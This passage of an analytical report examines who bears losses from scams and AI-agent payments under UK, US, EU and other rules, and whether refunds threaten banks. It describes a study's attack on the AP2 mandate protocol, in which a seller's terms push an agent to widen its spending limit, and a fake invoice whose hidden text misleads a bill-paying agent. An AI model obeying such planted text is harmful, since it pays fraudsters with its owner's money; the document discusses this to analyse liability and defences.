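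Lawyers describe such permissions in different ways. Pinsent Masons points out that someone who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month has not specifically authorised any individual payment. Conventus Law describes payments as unauthorised when they follow deceptive instructions to an agent. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) suggests treating consent as a set of limits, such as on amounts, payees and duration, and judging whether the agent kept to the substance of its authority. These views do not settle how a court would rule if the owner had set vague limits.

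Ombudsman cases on remote access are partly comparable to Case C. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6124260*, an investigator thought a customer had authorised a card payment that he approved in his app, but not a £24,000 transfer that a scammer had probably made by remote access, because he neither knew about the transfer nor consented to it. The owner in Case C also didn't know about the payment, but she had given the agent standing permission to make payments like it.

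She could also try to claim under the refund rule. Her firm counts as a "consumer" because it has fewer than ten employees and a small enough turnover or balance sheet. But the rule may not cover her loss, because it requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and he deceived her software.

If a human bookkeeper had fallen for the same invoice, the firm would have a good claim. In Mr C's case, the "consumer" was his company, which the criminals could deceive only by deceiving him. An ombudsman could extend this reasoning to software that pays a firm's bills, and it would be odd for the firm to lose its protection by replacing its bookkeeper. But a bank could argue that software is not a person and that nobody at the firm believed anything false.

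The firm would therefore recover £900 if the payment was unauthorised, £800 if it was a scam on a consumer and the bank deducted the excess, and nothing otherwise. It is also unclear how the carelessness test would apply. A bank must bring a warning to the customer's attention, but here the agent might be the only one to see that the name did not match. The bank could still argue that the firm was grossly negligent in letting software change a supplier's bank details without asking anyone.

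Responsibility might instead fall on whoever supplied the agent. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a supplier that is a payment initiation provider (a regulated company that starts payments from customers' bank accounts) would remain responsible for what its systems do. Other suppliers may try to exclude liability in their contracts. In a survey reported in Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks*, only 18% of respondents thought the AI vendor should bear the loss from a disputed £2,000 purchase. Another 21% thought the loss should be shared, and 24% thought it depended on the circumstances.

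In July 2026 the UK government's *Modernising payment services regulation consultation* asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for AI agents. The question does not mention scam refunds, and the Payment Systems Regulator did not list agents among its planned changes to the refund rule. If officials update only the unauthorised-payment rules or only the refund rule, the gap between them could remain.

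#### The same payment in the US and the EU

Regulation E protects individuals, so an American firm in Case C would probably have to rely on the rules for business transfers. Under those rules, liability depends on whether the bank had reasonable security procedures and followed them. The agent used the firm's own login, so the firm would probably lose its $900.

Suppose a consumer's AI agent pays a fake electricity bill. If the agent is her tool, she initiated the payment and has no right to a refund. She also has no right to a refund if the agent is like a relative she trusted with her card. Under the CFPB's official commentary, a customer bears the loss when someone she has given access exceeds his authority, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting his payments. Her best argument is that the criminal took control of the agent and so made the payment himself, as he would with a stolen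 passcode. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* lists liability under Regulation E among the unresolved problems.

Ashurst explains that current EU law, like UK law, treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. The same argument about the scope of consent therefore arises. The new regulation's refund for impersonation would not help the firm in Case C, because the firm is not a consumer and the fraudster posed as a supplier, not as the firm's bank. The firm would have to argue that the banks failed to monitor the payment or ignored good reasons to suspect fraud. A bank that carries out the name check wrongly must also refund the payment, but that does not help the firm if the bank reported the mismatch correctly and the agent went ahead with the payment.

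### What a signed mandate proves

One proposed solution is a tamper-proof record of what the customer allowed the agent to do. Four major standards for agent payments appeared within about a year, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026). They include the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025 and extended in April 2026 to purchases made while the user is away.

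For such a purchase, the user first approves an "open mandate", a digitally signed set of limits such as a maximum price and a list of permitted payees. It specifies the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use the mandate. When the agent finds something to buy, the seller signs the final order and the agent signs a "closed mandate" for it. The closed mandate includes a hash, a code computed from the order, so that any change to the order can be detected. The seller and the payment firms check the signatures and limits before the money moves.

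Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high-risk, assuming no added safeguards. They found no complete public AP2 service to test, so they built and attacked their own.

In one attack, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. A software update has made the agent's approval step accept exceptions too easily. The seller claims in its terms that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its pricing tool supplies a range of $50 to $80 but no payee. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money. The user sees the higher limit and the missing restriction described as "headroom" for the checkout and approves the mandate. The seller then charges $80, and every signature is valid.

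A valid record thus proves that someone used a particular key to approve particular terms, and that nobody has changed them since. It does not prove that the right person held the key or that the terms matched what the customer wanted. It also leaves out the web pages and messages that influenced the agent before it signed. Ashfords argues that resolving a dispute would also require this information and any warning signs the agent met, but a log of it could reveal a great deal about the customer's life or business.

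Even the signed records may not show who was at fault. Seven of the 48 threats concern accountability. For example, a marketplace's signature can hide which seller set the terms, and firms can destroy evidence by following rules that require them to delete data.

If a similar system covered supplier invoices, it could prevent Case C. A mandate that allowed payments only to the supplier's existing account would make the payment fail, even if the agent followed the hidden text. But if the owner had signed a mandate to pay any invoice below £1,000, that mandate would help her bank argue that she had consented. Signed mandates would protect customers best if the default limits were narrow and a person had to approve any new payee.

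### Claims at high volume

Banks already struggle with some claims. In the first quarter of 2026, customers made about 86,500 claims under the UK rule, and banks spent more than five business days on 18% of them, or roughly 15,600. Since the rule began, about 2% of claims, or nearly 8,800, have taken more than 35 business days.

Banks also make mistakes. *Bank wrongly rejects fraud refunds for more than 1,000 customers* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the ombudsman ruled against Monzo, a digital bank, in 34% of 3,372 fraud and scam cases in a year. This figure covers only cases that customers took to the ombudsman, and some involved other kinds of fraud, so it does not show how often Monzo is wrong overall.

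A modest rise in claims can cause long delays. Imagine a bank whose staff can decide 1,000 claims a week and which receives 900. If claims rise by 25%, it receives 1,125 a week and the backlog grows by 125. After eight weeks a new claim waits a full working week before anyone looks at it, which uses up the five-day limit. If claims double instead, the bank reaches that point in less than two weeks, and after about nine weeks a new claim waits 35 business days. (These figures are invented, and a real bank would hire staff or automate some decisions.)

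A bank could meet the deadline by paying doubtful claims without much investigation, and the equal split between banks encourages this. Suppose the refund would be £590, one doubtful claim in ten is false and an investigation always exposes it. Because the sending bank bears only half the refund, investigating saves it £29.50 per claim on average. If an investigation costs £40, paying the claim without investigating is cheaper.

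Forged evidence and mass-produced false claims are plausible problems, but the regulator's published figures do not show whether either has begun. AI makes it easy to fake a chat with a seller or a photograph of a broken parcel. Before AI made forgery easy, criminals were already forging documents for victims to show their banks, such as invoices for construction materials.

The payment itself is harder to fake. A false claimant has to send real money to an account at another bank, and that bank has its own records and pays half the refund. Someone who used the same few accounts for hundreds of claims would probably attract attention. But this protection is limited, because hiring a mule account costs much less than a typical refund. AI might also produce large numbers of honest but weak claims, such as ordinary disputes with sellers that a chatbot has described as scams. These would need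 no mule accounts, and staff would still have to read them.

EU banks will have more time. They will have 15 business days for impersonation claims, and they may also delay a refund for an unauthorised payment by up to 15 business days if they have good reason to suspect the customer of fraud, according to Freshfields.

### Which test would fail first

If scams doubled in a year, the tests that require the most judgement about each case would probably fail first. The likely order is:

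1. Australia's test of whether firms took "reasonable steps". For one loss, the complaints authority may have to examine a bank, a telecoms firm and a platform. The proposed automatic payments for losses below A$3,000 would remove many cases, but the larger ones would form a queue.
2. The EU's test of whether a bank had "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud. This also requires judgement, but the bank must prove its case and most of the evidence is in banks' records. The refund for bank impersonation should last longer, because it depends largely on which channel the criminal used.
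3. The UK's test of whether a claim is a genuine scam. Banks settle most claims quickly and rarely argue about carelessness. Under pressure they would probably pay more false claims before they made honest victims wait.
4. Singapore's checklist. A bank can usually show from its computer records whether it sent an alert or waited 12 hours.
5. The US test of who made the transfer. If the customer did so herself, the bank can reject the claim almost at once.

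The Australian and EU rules are not yet in operation, so the order of the first two is partly a guess. The American and Singaporean tests work well at high volume largely because they give deceived customers no refund, which leaves little to investigate. If AI agents made a large share of payments, the American test could move from last to near the top, because it depends on who initiated the transfer, which is harder to establish when an agent is involved.

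## Whether scam refunds could endanger banks or the financial system

If scams multiplied, refunds would first reduce banks' profits. They would threaten a bank's survival only if they exceeded its profits and used up much of its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. But a bank with plenty of capital can still fail if customers withdraw their money faster than it can raise cash. Fake news and AI agents are more likely than refunds to set off such withdrawals.

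### A stress calculation for large banks

British banks returned £319.7m to individual scam victims in 2025, according to UK Finance. If refunds became 5, 10 or 30 times as large, and Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest had to pay all of them, the three banks would owe about £1.6bn, £3.2bn or £9.6bn a year. Together they made roughly £20bn before tax in 2024. If they keep three-quarters of that after tax and earn a 12.5% return on equity, which Frontier Economics treats as typical of a UK bank, their shareholders' equity is about £120bn.

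The calculation also assumes that the three banks have no insurance, do not raise their prices and do nothing new to stop scams. Their reported profits already account for refunds at roughly today's level, so only the increase would reduce those profits further.

| Refunds compared with 2025 | Total refunds | Extra cost | Extra cost as share of yearly profit | Extra cost as share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
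| 5 times | £1.6bn | £1.3bn | 6% | 1% |
| 10 times | £3.2bn | £2.9bn | 14% | 2% |
| 30 times | £9.6bn | £9.3bn | 46% | 8% |

The three banks would still make a profit if refunds rose to 30 times today's level. Refunds would have to reach about 63 times their 2025 level to eliminate the banks' profit and start reducing their capital.

A thirtyfold rise in refunds is also hard to imagine. Banks recorded about 240,600 personal cases in 2025, so 30 times as many would be 7.2 million, or one a year for every eight adults. Refunds could rise that much with fewer cases if the average loss grew. At recent growth rates of 19% to 25% a year, a fivefold rise would take seven to nine years and a thirtyfold rise 15 to 20.

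The starting figure is slightly too high because it includes money that banks recovered from mule accounts, but it leaves out the cost of fraud teams, software and claims staff. Frontier Economics estimates that the UK's scam policies added £44m to £56m a year to those costs. If these added costs also grew thirtyfold, banks would have to pay another £1.3bn to £1.6bn a year.

The least realistic assumption is that banks would not respond. After October 2024 the share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%, but Frontier Economics found that fraud fell, so total refunds did not change. Banks facing ten times as many scams would probably protect their profits by holding or refusing many more payments, including some from honest customers.

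The banks would be less able to absorb refunds if scams surged during a recession, when bad loans might already have used up their profits. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) judged the banking system strong enough to support households and businesses even in a period of stress. Refunds at five or ten times today's level look too small to change that judgement.

### Smaller firms with thinner margins

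Market-wide totals hide large differences between firms. Frontier Economics found that the change in yearly refund costs ranged from a £14m fall at one firm to an £18m rise at another. For most firms, refunds either fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue. Three firms had increases of more than 1% of revenue, the largest being 2.6%.

To judge how serious that is, Frontier Economics imagined a typical bank whose costs are 60% of its revenue, leaving 40% as profit. Losing 2.6% of revenue reduces this bank's profit by 6.5% and lowers its return on equity from 12.5% to 11.7%. A loss about 15 times as large would erase the profit. Frontier Economics concluded that the effect was material but unlikely to threaten any firm's survival.

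That conclusion depends heavily on the 60% figure, which comes from a typical bank rather than the exposed firm. A young payment firm may spend nearly all its revenue on growth.

| Costs as a share of revenue | Profit lost when refunds rise by 2.6% of revenue | Increase that would erase the profit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.5% | 15 times as large |
| 80% | 13% | 8 times as large |
| 90% | 26% | 4 times as large |
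| 95% | 52% | Twice as large |

Suppose the exposed firm has a typical bank's costs and paid no refunds before the rule took effect in October 2024, so that its refunds now equal 2.6% of revenue. If those refunds grew fivefold, its return on equity would fall to about 8.4%, and if they grew tenfold, to 4.4%. If they grew 30-fold, it would lose about 12% of its equity every year. If the firm already paid some refunds before the rule, its refunds now exceed 2.6% of revenue, and a smaller increase would wipe out its profit.

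So far there is little sign of payment firms failing. The number entering insolvency has stayed stable, though one small British firm, Tred, left the market in early 2025 and cited the refund rule as a main reason. A large firm told Frontier Economics that the cost was "not like killing us like it might kill tiny little firms". Insolvency figures exclude firms that never open or that sell themselves to a larger rival.

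Some investors may also be nervous. One small firm complained that investors know part of their money will go on reimbursing fraud victims. Britain's share of global fintech investment has fallen from about 12% before 2023 to 7–8% since 2024, but Frontier Economics found no evidence that refunds caused this. The usual explanation is that investment has shifted towards the United States.

For many digital banks, preventing fraud may cost more than the fraud itself. PYMNTS's *Fraud Becomes a Bigger Cost of Running a Neobank* (2026) reports that average fraud losses at digital banks and similar firms rose from $800,000 to $2.84m, while spending on prevention rose from $1.8m to $8m. Losses per dollar handled fell by a fifth. If the averages are comparable, total losses grew because the firms were handling more than four times as much money.

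#### One large fraud

Yearly averages also hide the danger of a single large case. The City of London Police are investigating the 79th Group, a collapsed investment firm whose victims may have lost more than £200m. Banks have already refunded some of those losses as authorised scams. For comparison, £200m is more than three-fifths of the total refunded to personal victims of these scams in 2025.

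The UK rule caps what a bank owes on each claim but not the total it owes for one fraud. Suppose a scheme took £200m from thousands of people through accounts at one payment firm, and every pound qualified for a refund. The victims' banks would split £100m between them, but the payment firm would owe the other £100m by itself. It might also have to wait months to learn whether the case was a scam or only a bad investment, and so whether it had to pay.

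The failure of such a firm would affect the wider system mainly if other firms depended on it. Some payment companies connect to Faster Payments only through another firm. If that firm closed suddenly, those companies' customers might be unable to send or receive money, even though their own provider was sound.

### What capital and insurance would cover

Regulators measure a bank's capital against its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. In July 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) reaffirmed a benchmark for the banking system as a whole: Tier 1 capital, the main loss-absorbing kind, should be about 13% of risk-weighted assets. This is equivalent to about 11% for common equity, the part of Tier 1 that absorbs losses first. The Bank kept the 13% benchmark in November, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC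 plans lower bank capital floors* (2026).

If a bank with £100bn of risk-weighted assets and £11bn of common equity otherwise broke even for a year but paid an extra £500m in refunds, its capital ratio would fall from 11% to 10.5%. The bank would be weaker but far from running out of capital.

Refunds count as operational losses, along with other fraud, computer failures and legal costs. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, has a formula for the capital that banks need against such losses:

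capital = S × ln[e − 1 + (15A ÷ S)^0.8]

S depends on the bank's size and is 12% of the first €1bn of a broad measure of income, plus 15% of the next €29bn and 18% of the rest. A is the bank's average yearly operational loss over the past ten years. The logarithm acts as a multiplier and is one when 15 times A equals S.

A bank with €2bn of income has a baseline operational-risk capital requirement of €270m, which is then scaled by a multiplier based on its past losses. Suppose scam refunds are its only operational losses and have averaged €18m a year, which gives a multiplier of one. If refunds rise tenfold for one year, the ten-year average rises to €34.2m and the multiplier to about 1.22. The bank then needs roughly €60m more capital, on top of the extra €162m it paid in refunds. If refunds stayed ten times as high for a decade, the multiplier would reach about 2.1.

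The standard also lets national regulators fix the multiplier at one, so that past losses no longer count. Two banks of the same size then need the same capital under the formula, even if one pays ten times as much in refunds. This spares a bank from raising capital just after a bad year, but it also removes a penalty for weak fraud controls. Supervisors can compensate by setting extra requirements for a bank whose controls worry them.

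Payment and e-money firms have much less protection against losses than banks. The law requires them to hold far less capital because they do not lend out customers' money and generally must keep it separate. An e-money firm must usually hold capital of about 2% of its customers' balances, so a firm with £50m in balances would need only £1m. Its half of a refund at the £85,000 cap could be £42,450, so 24 such claims would use up that £1m. Keeping customers' money separate should protect most of it if the firm fails, but customers may have to wait to get it back.

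Insurance would help mainly with rare, large losses. A bank that expects £10m of refunds every year gains little by insuring them, because the insurer would charge at least £10m plus its own costs. A small firm would gain more from a policy that covered only refunds above, say, £2m a year, because it could protect the firm from the losses of one disastrous case.

Insurers that cover scam losses depend on their customers having bad years at different times. If AI made scams cheaper to run, claims could rise at every bank at once, and insurers could charge more or stop covering scams when policies came up for renewal. A bank with generous cover would also have less reason to prevent scams, so an insurer would probably set a large deductible.

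### Withdrawals set off by fakes and AI agents

A bank run, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once, can happen without any refunds. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42bn in one day from Silicon Valley Bank in California after it disclosed losses on its investments. A false report could have a similar effect if enough people believed it, and AI makes it cheap to produce a video in which a bank's chief executive appears to admit that the bank cannot pay.

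The caller in Case A privately tells the woman the same rumour, that her money is not safe where it is. If callers using cloned voices told this to hundreds of thousands of one bank's customers in a single day, some would send their money to mule accounts. Others might recognise the scam but still move their savings to a different bank as a precaution.

Researchers cannot ethically test whether false rumours make people withdraw their money by spreading one about a real bank. They can ask people whether they would move their money after seeing a fake video, or observe what people do with pretend accounts. But people often don't do what they say they would, and a survey cannot reproduce the experience of seeing everyone else withdraw.

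Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could make bank runs faster (*Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*). Agents could watch for better interest rates or signs of trouble and move their owners' deposits. If many did so at once, a run could develop in minutes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026).

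Barr was warning about a possible run, not describing one that had happened. But he said major banks already report AI agents trying to act inside customers' accounts, and that the banks cannot always verify an agent's identity or what its owner has allowed it to do.

The danger depends on how much money agents control and how alike they are. Suppose a bank has £50bn of deposits and £10bn of cash and assets it can sell at once. If agents manage 5% of the deposits and withdraw them all together, the bank can cover the £2.5bn, but if they manage 25%, it needs £12.5bn and runs short. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports a related point from Barr, that traders in financial markets who use a few AI models trained on overlapping data might react to news in the same way.

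Central banks can lend to a sound bank that is short of cash, and deposit insurance gives most households little reason to join a bank run. An AI agent might move insured money anyway, because moving it costs almost nothing.

Banks' powers to stop scams would not help much in a bank run. Since October 2024, British banks have had more time to hold a payment when they suspect fraud or dishonesty, but a frightened customer moving her own savings is doing nothing dishonest. Delaying her payment could also look like proof that the bank had run out of money.

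### Distrust and delay in everyday payments

Scams could also do slower damage by making people reluctant to use bank transfers. Raja Qasim, who examines banks' technology for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, argues in a personal capacity that AI-assisted fraud can undermine confidence in banking (*Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*). He adds that such fraud, if unchecked, could contribute to wider weaknesses in the financial system.

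Use of Faster Payments has kept growing in Britain, and the evidence that refunds affect trust is weak. If confidence did fall, many shoppers could go back to cards, which would be inconvenient and costly for some shops but would fall well short of a financial crisis. Refunds might limit any loss of confidence, so a refund rule could make the payment system more stable even if it reduces banks' profits.

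Payment delays could spread faster than distrust. In a hypothetical example, if £10bn of instant payments pass between banks each day and banks hold 1% of that money for two days, £200m is delayed at any time. If a wave of scams led banks to hold 10%, the amount would rise to £2bn. The economy as a whole could manage with that delay, but if a firm could not pay its staff, they might be unable to pay their rent.

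The Bank of England said in July that payments made by AI agents raise questions about fraud detection, liability and the cash needed to deal with failed, disputed or reversed payments. If banks reversed thousands of mistaken payments at once, some of the businesses that received the money would already have spent it.

The Bank also cited the International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) concern that AI systems can give varying results, whereas payment systems need certainty. In November, the Bank warned that autonomous AI could amplify pressures on liquidity (the cash available to make payments), according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

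### When many banks use the same supplier

Of 23 payment firms that answered a question from Frontier Economics, 12 had used outside suppliers to combat authorised scams since 2023. The suppliers mostly built profiles of customers and their transactions to make unusual payments easier to spot. The figure does not show how many firms relied on the same supplier, which is what matters for financial stability.

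If six banks send every payment to one company for a fraud score and its computers fail on payday, each bank must either let payments through unscored, which criminals could exploit, or hold them, which would leave workers unpaid. If the company's software missed a type of scam, the problem could last longer than a breakdown and would raise refunds at all six banks at the same time.

In July the Bank of England described a similar danger from cyber-attacks. Even if large banks strengthened their own defences, an attack on a shared supplier, or a precautionary shutdown of that supplier, could affect several institutions at once. The IMF has also emphasised this. In a survey from the first half of 2026, 82% of respondents named cyber-attacks among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system.

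British regulators are gaining powers over suppliers designated as critical, but the Bank of England noted that other important technology suppliers may fall below the threshold. A specialist fraud-detection company could easily be one of them.

Official concern about shared suppliers grew during the year. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that advances in AI agents and freely available models were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat, and pointed to growing dependence on common technologies and providers. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned of heavy reliance on a small cluster of outside suppliers. In June, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the main economies, was consulting on sound practices for adopting AI.

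These warnings concern AI, cyber-attacks and suppliers. The Bank's July summary of the main threats listed hedge-fund borrowing, government debt, high share prices and cyber-attacks, but not scam refunds. The stress calculation for the large banks may explain this omission.

### Who is fragile under each rule

A liability rule determines who bears the losses from a surge in scams, as well as from a single scam. Under the US rule, most of those losses fall on households. British personal customers lost £500.8m to authorised scams in 2025 and got back £319.7m, which left them about £181m worse off. If losses and refunds both grew tenfold, customers would lose £5bn and bear £1.8bn of it. Without refunds, they would bear all £5bn.

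That would be a small sum for the country's households overall, but the victims in about 2.4 million cases would bear it. Someone who loses her savings has less to live on if she loses her job, and she may fall behind on her mortgage. Banks could then bear some of the loss as bad debt. The Bank of England said in November that higher interest rates and living costs were already reducing some households' financial headroom.

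In June 2026 Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported that the UK was still the only country to make scam refunds compulsory. Small firms with low profits are the most fragile there, especially those that receive a large share of the stolen money.

The EU's planned refund for bank impersonation has no cap, and the customer's own bank pays it. A small bank could therefore suffer heavy losses if criminals copied its phone number and called its wealthiest customers. Households would bear more of the losses from other scams in Europe.

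Under Singapore's framework, a bank's liability can jump suddenly. If its alert system fails for a weekend, the bank could owe the full amount of every phishing loss that resulted.

Australia's rule will spread the risk from scam refunds across banks, telecoms firms and platforms. A firm with one faulty system could face many claims, as well as fines. If firms generally take reasonable steps and scams grow anyway, households would bear most of the added losses, except any small ones that firms have to refund automatically.

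### Evidence that would change this assessment

Refunds would look more dangerous if several payment firms failed within a few months, mainly because of refunds. Regulators could spot this risk early by regularly comparing each firm's refunds with its revenue and capital, and counting its unsettled claims. They can tell little from a national total of £320m about the risk to a firm with £1m of capital.

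Changes to the UK rule could also increase the risk to some firms. Removing the £85,000 cap would barely affect the large banks, since more than 95% of the money that qualifies for a refund is already within it. But a £700,000 loss like the Philipps' could then cost one receiving firm £350,000. Extending refunds to cryptocurrency would increase the amount firms have to refund, and some of the firms involved might be small.

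Regulators would learn more about the other dangers from a list of each bank's fraud-detection suppliers and from figures on how much money AI agents can move without their owners' approval. A run on a sound bank that began with a fake video would be the clearest reason to reconsider this assessment, even if every depositor eventually got their money back.
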